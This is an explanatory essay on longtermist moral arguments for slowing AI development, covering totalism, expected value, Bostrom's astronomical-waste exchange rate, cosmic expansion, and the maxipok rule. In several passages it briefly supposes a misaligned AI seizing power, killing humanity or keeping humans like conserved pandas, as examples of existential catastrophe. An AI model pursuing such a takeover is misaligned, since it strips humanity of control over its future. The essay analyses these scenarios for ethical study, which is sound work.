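# Longtermist arguments for caution and delay in AI development

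## The moral views behind the argument for delay

Longtermism is the view that people today should give high moral priority to making the far future go well, over thousands or even millions of years. Philosophers developed it over roughly the last two decades. Many of its supporters regard advanced artificial intelligence as one of the largest threats to that future, and some conclude that the world should slow AI down. If a failure in AI could end civilization or permanently spoil it, and if future lives count as much as present ones, then reducing that danger even slightly might justify giving up years or decades of progress.

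Suppose that governments or companies hold back the most capable AI systems for ten years. Researchers would gain time to make the systems safer, which would lower the chance of catastrophe, but people alive now would go without the systems' benefits in the meantime. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) notes that about 170,000 people die every day, and argues that superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field) might cure their diseases and reverse ageing. Whether the added safety is worth the wait depends partly on facts about AI and partly on whose losses are counted, a question to which longtermists give a distinctive answer.

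### Totalism, impartiality and expected value

Totalism is the view that an outcome is better the more total wellbeing it contains, summed over the lifetimes of everyone who ever lives. Creating a happy life adds as much to the total as giving the same amount of wellbeing to someone who already exists. A totalist therefore counts the absence of future generations as a loss, even though nobody would exist to suffer it. Totalism only ranks outcomes, while total utilitarianism also requires people to bring about the best outcome they can.

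Impartiality over time means that a given amount of wellbeing counts the same whenever it occurs. The opposite is pure time preference, the economists' term for discounting later benefits merely because they come later. Even at a low discount rate of 1% a year, a life a thousand years from now would count for about one twenty-thousandth of a life today.

The argument also requires a way to compare actions with uncertain outcomes. The usual choice is expected value, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Suppose that 100 trillion people will live if humanity survives the near future. Lowering the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point then has the same expected value as saving a million lives.

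That example comes from *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, by the philosophers Greaves and MacAskill (2021), the most thorough defence of the longtermist position. It is now a chapter of Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad's *Essays on Longtermism* (2025). Strong longtermism is the view that, in the most important decisions made today, effects on the far future matter most. The far future here means everything after some distant date, say a hundred years from now. Greaves and MacAskill split the view into two claims about those decisions. The first is that every option that is near-best overall is also near-best for the far future. The second is that every such option delivers much larger benefits in the far future than in the near future.

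Their case rests on comparing the good that money does when spent on malaria bednets and on preventing an AI catastrophe. Bednets save a life for about $4,000, so $100 saves 0.025 lives. For AI, they assume a 0.1% chance of catastrophe over the coming century and that $1 billion of well-aimed spending would cut that risk by 1%, from 0.1% to 0.099%. Even if humanity never leaves Earth and only 100 trillion people are still to come, $100 then does as much good as saving 100 lives, or 4,000 times as much as it does when spent on bednets. They concede that no hard quantitative evidence supports the AI figures, but regard them as conservative.

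This calculation concerns spending on AI safety and policy. It does not show that anyone should slow AI, because delay causes losses in the far future as well as the near future. If civilization will one day settle other star systems, starting later permanently wastes some of their energy. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated that each second of delay forfeits the potential for more than ten trillion human lives, even if all of them are biological. Someone could accept strong longtermism and conclude that AI development should go faster. Greaves and Tarsney (2023), in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, observe that the standard case for longtermism covers only a few risks and choices, so applying it to the pace of AI requires a separate argument.

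### Extinction and existential catastrophe

Bostrom's answer to the problem of waste was that failing to reach the stars at all is far worse than reaching them late. The idea goes back to a comparison that the philosopher Derek Parfit made in a 1984 book and that Bostrom (2013) quotes in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit believed that most people see the greater difference between peace and the war with survivors, but thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater.

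Some arithmetic shows why a totalist agrees. With a world population of eight billion, the war that kills 99% leaves 80 million people alive and kills about 7.9 billion. If the survivors die too, no later generation will exist. Bostrom calculates that a billion people living on Earth for another billion years would amount to at least 10¹⁶ lives of normal length. On that figure, the final 1% of deaths means the loss of more than a million times as many lives as the first 99%. For someone who counts only the people alive when the war breaks out, the last step adds 80 million deaths to 7.9 billion.

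The comparison assumes that the survivors rebuild. If they and their descendants instead remain few and poor until the Earth becomes uninhabitable, the war they survived destroys nearly as much as one that kills everyone. Longtermists therefore use a wider concept than extinction, that of an existential catastrophe, which is the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or the permanent and drastic loss of its potential. An existential risk is a risk of such a catastrophe.

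Human extinction is neither necessary nor sufficient for an existential catastrophe, and Greaves (2023) gives examples of both points in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*. *Homo sapiens* will die out eventually, if only because the universe will run down, and extinction as late as physics allows is not a catastrophe in any sense that could guide a decision. Extinction also need not be a catastrophe if humans evolve into another species or are replaced by artificial beings whose lives go just as well. A totalitarian regime, however, could take permanent control of the world and keep most people in misery, which would destroy most of the value of humanity's future even though billions of people would still be alive. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), from the research group Forethought, adds the case of a misaligned AI, one with goals its makers did not intend, that takes power and creates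 a nearly worthless future while conserving humans much as humans conserve giant pandas.

Greaves suggests that an existential catastrophe must destroy a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future, and thinks that either 50% or 90% would be a reasonable threshold. The imprecision doesn't matter in clear cases. But a change that permanently reduces civilization's value by a tenth is not an existential catastrophe under either threshold, even though it would be far worse than any war in history by totalist standards. Bostrom's rule of thumb maxipok, which tells altruists to maximize the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, does not take losses of that size into account.

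The definition also leaves open whether an AI takeover, meaning the permanent loss of human control over the future to AI systems, is an existential catastrophe. Bostrom uses "humanity" for all intelligent life that originates on Earth, which can include machines. A takeover that kills every human might still leave a large civilization of machines. Whether the takeover is an existential catastrophe then depends on how valuable that civilization would be, so a supporter of delay has to argue that it is one.

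### What the argument can do without

Few people are total utilitarians who maximize expected value and treat all times alike, but the argument's defenders say it does not require all of these views. Greaves and MacAskill class both expected value and total utilitarianism as inessential assumptions. A risk-averse person, for instance, cares more than an expected-value maximizer about avoiding the worst outcomes, and Greaves and MacAskill think this strengthens the case for preventing catastrophe. That seems right for safety research. It holds for a delay only if the delay lowers the overall risk, since a risk-averse person would prefer whichever option has the smaller chance of disaster.

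The argument can also relax its assumption about aggregation, the adding up of value across lives. Bostrom allowed in 2003 that value might not grow in proportion to the number of happy people, perhaps because diversity is part of what makes a world good and each further billion people adds less of it. He held that the conclusion survives as long as some significant part of the good keeps adding up. On other moral theories, many small claims can never combine to outweigh one person's very serious claim. Karri Heikkinen argues in a 2021 essay that these theories conflict too deeply with strong longtermism to be reconciled with it, and that longtermists would do better to argue against them than to accommodate them. The objection to aggregation has force against delay in particular, because the people a delay would harm most are identifiable patients with fatal diseases, while each future person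 gains only a slightly better chance of a good life, or of any life.

The two main defences conflict less over time discounting than they appear to. Bostrom wrote that some discounting would leave the conclusion unchanged, while Greaves and MacAskill call a zero rate of pure time preference near-essential and say that even a modest positive rate would defeat their argument. Bostrom's remark, however, was about the claim that settling space slowly wastes an enormous amount of value, and that amount can still be enormous after a mild discount. The case for delay depends instead on how the share of the future's value lost by waiting a year compares with the share saved by reducing risk. At a constant discount rate of 1% a year, delaying the whole future by one year loses about 1% of its value, however large that value is. If survival is otherwise likely, a one-percentage-point cut in risk then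 justifies about one year of delay, compared with more than 10 million years in Bostrom's undiscounted estimate. At 0.1% it would justify about ten years, so a supporter of delay can accept some discounting, but very little.

Giving up totalism can change the conclusion entirely. On a person-affecting view, only the welfare of people who exist, or will exist anyway, matters. Extinction is then terrible for those it kills, but the absence of later generations doesn't make it worse. Bostrom pointed out in 2003 that this view gives reason to want advanced technology soon as well as safely, because it might arrive in time to save people now alive from ageing. Where speed and safety conflict, a total utilitarian should always choose safety, whereas a person-affecting utilitarian must weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying in a catastrophe. This can strongly favour speed.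 In the simplest model of Bostrom's 2026 paper, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it. If the only options are to launch now or never, launching raises their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97%. When waiting makes the launch safer, a delay is often the better choice in the paper's analysis, though typically one of months or a few years.

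Part of the longtermist case holds even without totalism. Greaves and MacAskill point out that many AI catastrophes would still leave a large future population, perhaps mostly of digital minds or of subjects of a permanent dictatorship. Preventing such an outcome makes the lives of future people better without greatly changing their number, and many theories that reject totalism still count this as a large gain. The exceptions are theories on which futures containing different people cannot be compared at all, and Greaves and MacAskill consider these theories implausible. Their reply works best for takeovers and dictatorships that leave many beings capable of wellbeing. The longtermist case for preventing a catastrophe that kills everyone still needs totalism or something close to it.

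### The argument as a set of premises

In its totalist form, the argument for a particular proposal to slow AI runs as follows.

1. An outcome is better the more total wellbeing it contains, no matter whose wellbeing it is or when it occurs.
2. Of two options, the one with the higher expected value is better, even when the probabilities are tiny or rest on judgment alone.
3. If civilization avoids existential catastrophe, its future will in expectation be vast, and good on balance.
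4. An AI takeover, or another disaster that advanced AI could cause, would destroy most of that value.
5. The proposed delay would lower the transition risk, which is the one-off risk of existential catastrophe in passing to superintelligence.
6. New dangers would not cancel this gain. During the delay the world remains exposed to background risk from other causes, such as engineered pandemics. AI development may move to less careful developers, and a pause may harden into permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives without ever reaching the technology it needs to realize its potential.
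7. The years lost would cost a smaller share of the future's value than the cut in risk would save.
8. The delay would not leave the surviving civilization with values or institutions so much worse that they undo the gain.
9. When the far future favours an option this strongly, people ought to take it, by the means that the proposal involves.

Therefore people ought to adopt the proposal.

Premises 1 to 8 support only the claim that the delay is better than no delay, and a short formula shows how they fit together. Let *p* be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe without the delay, and *V* the expected value of the future if civilization avoids it. Let *p′* and *V′* be the same quantities with the delay. If a future after a catastrophe is worth roughly nothing, the delay is better exactly when *p′V′* is greater than *pV*. For example, a delay that raises the chance of survival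 from 90% to 91% is better than no delay as long as it lowers the value of the surviving future by less than about 1.1%.

The size of the future does not settle this comparison, because doubling both *V* and *V′* does not change the answer. A long future strengthens the case for delay because ten years is a tiny fraction of it, and a populous future does so because its value outweighs the benefits that living people forgo. Neither helps if premise 5 or 6 is false. A delay that raised the overall risk of catastrophe would be a mistake by longtermist standards, and a larger future would make that mistake worse.

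## How much delay a cut in existential risk is worth

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom put rough numbers on both sides of premise 7, which compares the value lost through delay with the value saved by reducing existential risk. He concluded that delay can be worthwhile if it reduces the risk of losing the whole future, even though the loss from delay, considered alone, seems large enough to rule out any delay.

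### The lives lost by waiting

Bostrom estimated how many potential lives we would lose by delaying settlement of the Virgo Supercluster, the cluster of galaxy groups that includes the Milky Way. He chose this small part of the universe because another civilization would be more likely to settle some of a larger region first.

The supercluster has roughly 10¹³ stars. With advanced nanotechnology, a planet-sized computer might draw enough power from one star to perform 10⁴² operations per second. A human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷ per second, and Bostrom thinks that simulating realistic surroundings for it would take little extra computation. Each star could then support 10²⁵ simulated human minds at a time, and the whole supercluster 10³⁸. If a life lasts about a century, delaying by a century forfeits 10³⁸ lives. A century has about three billion seconds, so each second of delay forfeits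 about 3 × 10²⁸ lives, which Bostrom rounds to 10²⁹.

Bostrom gives a second estimate for people who doubt that a simulated mind could have a life worth living, or any experience at all. It assumes that ten billion biological humans live around an average star. The supercluster would then hold 10²³ people, and the loss would be over 10¹³ lives per second. He sets aside a much higher published figure, 10⁴⁶ lives per century, because it assumes that a civilization could use all the energy now going to waste, which no known technology comes close to doing.

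These numbers at first seem to favour speed. On the biological estimate, settling the supercluster one second earlier would add ten trillion lives. Saving that many with bednets, at $4,000 each, would cost $40 quadrillion, or several hundred times the world's annual economic output. A totalist counts lives added and lives saved equally, so even a tiny acceleration of technology seems to do more good than any ordinary charity. The same reasoning applies to someone who values knowledge, beauty or close relationships rather than happiness, provided that more is always better.

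### From lost lives to an exchange rate

The conclusion reverses once the comparison includes the risk of never settling the stars. Galaxies last billions of years, while any delay people could realistically cause would last years or decades. Bostrom therefore estimates that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

He did not spell out the derivation, but it is short. Suppose that a mature civilization would last *T* years if it started now, that each of those years would be equally valuable, and that it would end on the same date whenever it started. A delay of *d* years then removes the fraction *d*/*T* of the future's value, so *V′* = *V*(1 − *d*/*T*). By the earlier test, the delay is worthwhile when *p′V′* is greater than *pV*, where *p* and *p′* are the chances of survival without and with it. That holds when

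*d* < *T* × (*p′* − *p*) / *p′*.

If survival is likely, *p′* is close to 1 and the formula simplifies, so the years of delay worth accepting equal the cut in risk multiplied by the effective length of the future. For a billion-year future and a cut of one percentage point, that is 0.01 × 1 billion, or 10 million years.

The same cut in risk is worth somewhat more when survival is less likely. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, the philosopher Toby Ord considers a rise in the chance of survival from 80% to 81%. This multiplies the expected value of the future by 81/80, an increase of 1.25%. For a billion-year future, the full formula gives a break-even delay of about 12.3 million years.

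The results for three sizes of cut appear below. A million years is roughly the lifespan of a typical species, and the Earth should remain habitable for about a billion. Humanity would survive 10,000 years on average if the risk of extinction were a constant 1% per century.

| Cut in existential risk | Future of 10,000 years | Future of 1 million years | Future of 1 billion years |
|---|---|---|---|
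| 1 percentage point | 100 years | 10,000 years | 10 million years |
| 0.01 percentage points | 1 year | 100 years | 100,000 years |
| 0.000001 percentage points | about 50 minutes | about 4 days | 10 years |

The number of lives per second cancels out because it affects both sides of the comparison equally. Someone who rejects simulated minds and divides Bostrom's first estimate by 10¹⁵ therefore gets the same exchange rate as someone who accepts them. The rate does depend on how long the future lasts. To be worthwhile, a ten-year delay must cut existential risk by only 0.000001 percentage points if the future lasts a billion years, but by 0.1 percentage points if it lasts 10,000.

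Bostrom slightly overstated the case when he wrote that "even the slightest effect" on the probability of settling space outweighs any effect on its timing. If the future lasts a billion years, a one-year delay must cut existential risk by at least one ten-millionth of a percentage point to be worthwhile. That threshold is far below anything a forecaster could measure.

The effective length of the future is the value of the whole future divided by the value that one year of delay destroys. It can differ from the number of years that civilization lasts. If a year's delay destroys a billionth of the total value, the effective length is a billion years. Discounting at 1% a year reduces it to about 100 years.

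### Receding galaxies

Astronomy provides a better estimate of what we would lose by starting late. Space is expanding at an accelerating rate, and distant galaxies will eventually recede too fast for even light from Earth to reach them. According to Ord's *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), a signal sent today at the speed of light could reach galaxies now up to 16.5 billion light years away. The sphere within that distance contains about 20 billion galaxies, and its radius shrinks by about one light year every year. Because volume depends on the cube of the radius, the sphere's volume shrinks each year by about three parts in 16.5 billion, which Ord rounds to one part in 5 billion. Civilization thus loses the chance to reach about three galaxies a year.

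At this rate it takes 50 million years to lose 1% of the reachable universe. A delay of a billion years would lose about 20%, and one of 10 billion years about 80%. After roughly 150 billion years, only the 55 galaxies of the Local Group, which gravity holds together, would remain within reach. Slower spacecraft could reach fewer galaxies, but a given delay would lose nearly the same proportion of them at any speed from 2% to 100% of the speed of light.

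According to Ord, waiting a year would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of surviving until launch by one part in 5 billion, or if it improved what civilization achieved in each galaxy by the same proportion. This makes the effective length of the future about 5 billion years, and the break-even delays are five times those in the table's last column. A ten-year delay would need to cut the risk by only 0.0000002 percentage points. In *The precipice* (2020), Ord rejected a "grand strategy of haste" because what matters is the share of its potential that humanity loses each year, however many galaxies that share contains.

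The AI researcher Paul Christiano argued in 2013 that we should expect a loss of roughly this size. The universe has existed for more than 10 billion years, so it would be surprising if natural processes were now destroying much more than one part in 10 billion of its potential each year. This is only a rough check, but it doesn't depend on a detailed model of the expansion.

The stars are also burning their fuel, which was the waste Bostrom had in mind. How much this matters depends on a later civilization's technology. Stars turn less than 0.1% of their mass into light over their lifetimes, whereas matter falling into a black hole can release 5.7% of its mass as light. Ord points out that if engineers could harness even a reasonable fraction of the energy in ordinary matter, the starlight lost before they arrived would be insignificant.

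A civilization might even gather resources early and use them late, because the universe is cooling and erasing a bit of information takes less energy at lower temperatures. In principle, waiting 500 billion years would allow a trillion times as much computation from the same energy. Ord treats this as an upper bound, since it may be impossible to build a machine that works at such temperatures, and other researchers have questioned the strategy itself. But if the strategy works even in part, the main effect of a delay is to reduce the number of galaxies civilization can reach, and it loses very little of the time in which it could use the rest.

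All these figures assume that dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion, keeps a constant density. Observations fit that assumption but do not confirm it. If dark energy weakened enough for the acceleration to stop, there might be no finite limit on the number of reachable galaxies, and less would be lost by waiting. If it grew stronger, the expansion could eventually tear apart galaxies, planets and atoms. Ord notes that an ambitious civilization would then have much less time and need to be less patient.

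### Whether progress also brings the end closer

The argument so far assumes that civilization will end at a fixed date, such as when the last stars burn out, so a later start means a shorter future. But civilization might instead end because of something it invents, and then slower progress would also postpone the end. Ord works out both cases in his chapter, and Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) applies them to the common view that faster progress is good for humanity.

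Suppose a year at today's level is worth 1 unit and civilization's last year will be worth 100. A ten-year pause in all forms of progress adds ten years at today's level, worth 10 units. If the date of civilization's end is fixed, the pause also removes ten years at the final level, worth 1,000 units, for a net loss of 990. If the pause also delays the end by ten years, the world gains 10 units. Faster progress has the reverse effect. It replaces years like the present with better ones at the end if the date is fixed, but if it also makes the end come sooner, it only skips some years like the present, which is a loss as long as life today is worth living.

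Faster progress would not change when an asteroid impact, a supervolcanic eruption or the death of the Sun occurred, but it would probably bring nuclear war or the exhaustion of resources sooner. Ord does not judge which kind of ending is more likely. He concludes only that the historical evidence that progress has improved people's lives cannot establish that more progress is good in the long run, because it doesn't show whether progress also brings humanity's end closer.

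Assuming that civilization ends at a fixed date makes Bostrom's exchange rate less favourable to delay, because each year of delay then takes away a year of mature civilization. If AI itself ends civilization, a ten-year delay would give the world ten more years even if it did nothing for safety. This gain is small by longtermist standards, and it could disappear if those years exposed the world to other dangers. A supporter of delay can still accept the fixed date for the sake of argument, because the lost time matters little even then.

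The example also shows why the rule favours safety so strongly when the future is long. With a fixed end date, the pause loses 990 units whether civilization lasts a million years or a billion, provided that the final level is the same. A cut in risk protects every future year, so its value grows with the number of years.

This comparison weakens if value keeps rising steeply until the end, because the final years would hold an unusually large share of the total. If value grew with the cube of time, as it might while civilization spread through space at a constant speed, the last year would be worth four times the average, and the effective length of the future would be a quarter of its actual length. That would hardly change the case for delay. But if value grew by 2% a year until the end, each year of delay would reduce the total by about 2%. The effective length would be only about 50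 years, and a one-percentage-point cut in risk would justify a delay of about six months.

That second case is hard to reconcile with physical limits, though an economist used to steady growth might find it natural. Growth of 2% a year for 10,000 years would multiply value by about 10⁸⁶, and the reachable universe contains only about 20 billion galaxies. Ord also doubts that intrinsic value could grow exponentially for so long. It seems more plausible that value would rise rapidly to a long plateau, in which case the simple rule is roughly right.

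Real proposals differ from a uniform pause in two further ways. First, a proposal might slow AI permanently instead of stopping it for a set period. The delay used in the rule is then how many years later civilization reaches maturity. If reaching maturity would otherwise take 10,000 years, a pace 1% slower throughout would postpone it by about 100 years. Second, proposals usually slow only AI, while medicine, government and safety research continue, so a ten-year pause might delay maturity by less than ten years. It would also change the order in which technologies arrive, which could matter far more than the date of maturity. Ord calls deliberately changing this order differential progress, and notes that it needs a different argument from the one for or against progress in general.

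### What the exchange rate leaves out

The rule counts only the time lost from the long future and omits the people who would die during a delay and whom superintelligence might have saved. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 620 million people would die in ten years. Even if superintelligence would have prevented every one of those deaths, and each meant the loss of a full life, they would amount to about 0.000006% of Bostrom's estimate of 10¹⁶ lives on Earth over the next billion years. This is six times the share lost to the ten-year delay itself over the same period, so counting lost time alone substantially understates the break-even cut in risk. Including the deaths still raises that cut to only about 0.000007 percentage points. The objection that people would die during a delay is therefore correct, but it has little effect on the result for a totalist.

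A delay might also change how good the future is if civilization survives. Losing ten years from a billion-year future removes one part in 100 million of its value. If the delay also made the surviving civilization 0.001% worse, that loss would be a thousand times as large, and an equally small improvement would outweigh the lost years by the same factor. Beckstead (2013), in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, objected to Bostrom's conclusion on similar grounds. He agreed that maximizing humanity's long-term potential is extremely important, but argued that many kinds of action might affect that potential and that Bostrom's reasoning does not show that reducing existential risk is the best of them.

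Bostrom calculated how much delay a given cut in existential risk would be worth but did not show that any delay would produce such a cut, which is the largest gap in his argument. If a ten-year pause instead raised the overall risk by 0.01 percentage points, the expected loss would equal that of a 100,000-year delay, assuming a billion-year future. Someone who could show that faster AI development lowers existential risk could use the same calculation to argue for speed. A pause could also prolong exposure to other threats. If these posed a 0.1% risk of existential catastrophe during the pause, and superintelligence would have removed that risk, the expected loss from it would be 100,000 times the loss from the ten-year delay itself.

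Bostrom keeps this condition when he summarizes the result in his 2026 paper, writing that very long delays "can theoretically be impersonally optimal if they lower existential risk". "Impersonally" here means counting all possible future generations. His models of when to launch superintelligence consider only people who already exist, and he left the impersonal analysis for future work.

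## The maxipok rule and how to apply it

On Bostrom's exchange rate, even a small change in existential risk outweighs years of delay. An altruist could therefore skip most of the arithmetic and simply choose the option that makes existential catastrophe least likely. Bostrom called this rule maxipok, because it tells people to maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", by which he means one without an existential catastrophe.

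Bostrom first proposed the rule in *Existential Risks* (2002), where he called it "a kind of satisficing rule", meaning one that settles for whatever is good enough. Maxipok sorts outcomes into those that are good enough and those that are not, and does not rank them within either group. In the terms used earlier, it compares *p′* with *p* and ignores *V* and *V′*. A delay that raises the chance of survival from 90% to 91% therefore satisfies the rule, even if it makes the surviving future 5% less valuable and so lowers expected value by about 4%.

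Bostrom limits the rule to people acting "out of an impersonal concern for humankind as a whole", so it does not require parents or doctors to disregard the people in their care. Even then, he calls it a rule of thumb, not "a principle of absolute validity", because people have moral ends besides preventing existential catastrophe. He offers it as an aid to setting priorities, because unrestricted altruism is too scarce to use on projects that mainly make the giver feel good. A government deciding whether to slow AI acts partly for humanity and partly for its own citizens, so maxipok alone cannot determine what it should do.

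### The numbers behind the rule

The case for maxipok is that reducing existential risk does far more expected good than anything else an altruist could do. Bostrom supports this with three estimates of how much life an existential catastrophe would prevent. The lowest is the 10¹⁶ lives possible on Earth over the next billion years. The next allows for space settlement and assumes one star in a thousand has a planet where a billion people can live for a billion years, which gives 10³⁴ years of life. The highest assumes most future minds run on computers, which gives 10⁵⁴ years. The table converts years into lives of a century each and shows what cutting the risk by a millionth of a percentage point (10⁻⁸) would be worth.

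| Future | Lives at stake | Expected lives gained by the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Biological humans on Earth | 10¹⁶ | 10⁸ |
| Biological humans across the reachable universe | 10³² | 10²⁴ |
| Minds running on computers | 10⁵² | 10⁴⁴ |

Even on the lowest estimate, this tiny cut is worth 100 million lives.

Bostrom then gives the highest estimate only a 1% chance of being correct and considers cutting existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻²⁰. The expected gain is 10⁵² × 10⁻² × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰ lives. The paper instead gives a hundred billion times the value of a billion lives, which is only 10²⁰ lives. That figure is too low by a factor of ten billion, but correcting it would strengthen Bostrom's case and leave his conclusion unchanged. He acknowledges in a note that extremely small chances raise unsolved problems for this kind of reasoning.

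Bostrom also thinks that saving a billion lives would almost certainly change the total existential risk, for better or worse, and that this indirect effect would matter more than the lives themselves. With 10¹⁶ lives at stake, a change in risk of just 0.00001 percentage points is equivalent to a billion lives in expectation. If AI cured most diseases, a follower of maxipok would therefore care mainly about how the cures affected existential risk. Bostrom does not say how to work out whether that effect would be good or bad.

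### What counts as an OK outcome

Bostrom divides existential catastrophes into four classes according to whether humanity reaches technological maturity and what happens if it does. A civilization is technologically mature when its economic productivity and control over nature are close to the highest feasible levels.

- **Human extinction:** humanity dies out before reaching maturity.
- **Permanent stagnation:** humanity survives but never reaches maturity. Civilization might collapse and not recover, collapse again and again, or level off. It could level off under a regime that blocks new technology and uses surveillance to make its own overthrow impossible.
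- **Flawed realization:** humanity reaches maturity in a way that secures only a small part of the possible value and that nobody can later put right. For example, machines without consciousness might replace all biological minds, leaving a rich civilization with nobody to enjoy it. A good start might also decay because rival factions can no longer cooperate.
- **Subsequent ruination:** humanity reaches maturity with good prospects but later loses them, perhaps in a conflict with an extraterrestrial civilization.

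Bostrom thinks that people today can ignore subsequent ruination in practice, because they can influence what happens after technological maturity only by helping humanity reach it in good condition. He also suspects that the danger is small, because a mature civilization would have colonies that no single planetary disaster could destroy, few dangerous technologies left to discover, and superintelligent advice.

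An AI takeover could belong to more than one class. Bostrom's "humanity" includes machines that originate on Earth, so an AI that killed everyone and then built an advanced but worthless civilization would cause a flawed realization. Maxipok therefore covers more than a rule to prevent extinction would. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a narrower rule, which it calls Max-PS, of maximizing the chance that a civilization originating with humans survives. Someone following Max-PS would have little reason to work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, because a civilization of misaligned machines would still count as survival. The three rules classify outcomes as follows.

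| Outcome | Do humans survive? | Does a civilization of human origin survive? | Is it OK under maxipok? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pandemic kills everyone | No | No | No |
| AI kills everyone and builds a worthless civilization | No | Yes | No |
| A permanent dictatorship keeps most people in misery | Yes | Yes | No |
| Technology never advances much beyond today's level | Yes | Yes | No |
| Artificial beings with equally good lives gradually replace humans | No | Yes | Yes |

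Maxipok also gives very different advice from maximin, the similar-looking rule of choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. No option removes existential risk completely. Bostrom mentions the possibility that empty space in a remote galaxy has changed into a different physical state, and that this change is spreading towards Earth and will destroy everything. Extinction is therefore the worst case whatever anyone does, so maximin can only favour the option that is most pleasant if extinction is imminent. If launching an AI now carries a 10% risk of extinction and launching it later carries a 1% risk, maximin ignores the difference because the worst case is the same. Maxipok favours waiting, other things being equal. The political philosopher John Rawls used "maximin" for a separate principle about the prospects of the worst-off classes in society, which Bostrom's objection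 does not necessarily affect.

### Releasing a model

Suppose a company has trained a model that gives excellent medical advice but could also help a skilled user design a pathogen. To follow maxipok, the company would estimate the total existential risk if it released the model, withheld it, or released it with stronger safeguards. Each estimate would have to include indirect effects. Revenue from the release might pay for safety research, for instance, or for a more dangerous successor.

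If the advice would save a million lives, the lowest of Bostrom's estimates implies that an increase in existential risk of a hundred-millionth of a percentage point would cancel the benefit. No test of the model could detect such a small change, so the company would have to judge whether the release was likely to raise or lower the risk, and could easily get this wrong.

Bostrom's principle of differential technological development, from *Existential Risks*, offers some help with that judgment. The principle is to slow dangerous technologies and speed up those that protect against them, so that defences arrive first. In biotechnology, this means advancing vaccines, sensors and diagnostics while delaying biological weapons. The company might therefore give vaccine developers access to the model several months before anyone else. Bostrom considers an advance neutral for security if it helps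 attackers and defenders equally, unless it comes from a country that can be trusted to use the advantage responsibly.

### Funding safety work

A donor who follows maxipok should fund whatever reduces total existential risk most per dollar, whether or not that is AI safety. If $1 billion spent on AI safety cuts the risk by 0.001 percentage points, as Greaves and MacAskill assumed, it saves an expected 100 billion of the 10¹⁶ lives at stake, at one cent each. If the same money spent on pandemic defences would cut the risk by 0.002 percentage points, the donor should choose the defences, even though one cent per life is already very cheap.

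The rule also excludes some projects labelled as safety work. Research that makes chatbots more polite may be useful without affecting the chance of a takeover. Research that makes AI systems more reliable could even raise that chance if it mainly led companies to deploy powerful systems sooner. Bostrom worried in 2013 that new money for existential risk would go to minor dangers that established disciplines could study with familiar methods, at the expense of larger ones such as machine superintelligence. He suggested that the most cost-effective use of money might be to analyse a wide range of risks and possible responses. That advice suits a donor who cannot yet tell which projects reduce risk, but the analysis is useful only if someone acts on it.

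### Supporting a permanent ban

Maxipok can count against stopping AI forever. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, the campaigner Miotti (September 2026) urged states to act before another warning shot. Such a prohibition could end once researchers learned to build superintelligence safely, or it could last indefinitely. If an indefinite ban kept humanity from ever reaching technological maturity, it would cause an existential catastrophe of the stagnation class. By Bostrom's definition, a civilization can be mature without using every technology, as long as it could quickly develop and deploy them if it chose. A society that knew how to build superintelligence safely but chose not to could therefore still have an OK outcome, unless it had permanently lost the ability to reconsider.

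An example with invented figures shows how the rule separates these cases. Suppose that building superintelligence soon carries a 20% transition risk, and that a ban would give researchers enough time to lower it to 5%. The ban might also become permanent and prevent maturity. If the chance of that is 5%, the probability of an OK outcome is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, with the ban and 80% without it. If the chance is 30%, the probability with the ban falls to about 67%, and going ahead is better under maxipok. The two options are equal when the chance of permanence is about 16%. These calculations leave out background risk, which would make the ban less attractive.

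Bostrom compares humanity to a rocket in mid-air. A rocket is stable on the launch pad and in space, but one that hovers will eventually run out of fuel and crash. By analogy, staying at today's level of technology forever would be a mistake. It does not follow that humanity should hurry, and Bostrom says that the shortest path to technological maturity may not be the best one. In 2002 he did favour reaching superintelligence early, because people would have to face its dangers sooner or later and it could help to reduce other risks. That argument is weak if waiting would make superintelligence much safer, as supporters of delay believe.

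Maxipok also gives no way to choose between two options when neither has any chance of an OK outcome. That would be the case for a launch and a permanent ban if superintelligence were certain to destroy everything of value. A totalist would clearly prefer the ban, since even a stagnant civilization might contain 10¹⁶ good lives before the Earth became uninhabitable. Bostrom allows for such cases when he notes that one existential catastrophe could be beneficial if it prevented a worse one.

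### A rule of thumb or a claim

*Beyond Existential Risk* restates maxipok as a claim that can be true or false, then rejects it. The claim is that, in the decisions that matter most for the far future, any option that is near-best overall is also close to near-best at reducing existential risk. For example, it might require any option that achieves 90% of the greatest possible overall benefit to achieve at least 88% of the greatest possible benefit from reducing risk. The claim fails if some near-best options do much of their good by improving the futures in which civilization survives. The paper argues that such options exist. It also disputes the dichotomy that would rule them out, which holds that nearly all possible futures are either close to worthless or close to some very high value.

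In a forum reply (*All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*), Cotton-Barratt objected that calling maxipok false looks like a "type error", because a heuristic cannot be true or false. He argued that a heuristic will sometimes give wrong answers and should be judged by how often it gives good ones compared with the alternatives. He reserved the name "strong maxipok" for the claim that nearly all impartial altruists should adopt the rule as a guiding principle. He rejected that claim, but said that anyone who wants to replace the heuristic must offer practical guidance for finding better actions, not just prove that such actions exist.

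Bostrom's writing supports both readings. He called maxipok a rule of thumb in 2002 and again in 2013, but in *Astronomical Waste* he also told utilitarians to make reducing existential risk their first four priorities. For someone assessing a delay, the weaker reading is safer and still useful. They can quickly check whether the delay would lower the total risk, then look more closely wherever there is a specific reason to expect a change in the value of the surviving future. A pause that put one government in charge of all advanced AI, for example, would need that closer look.

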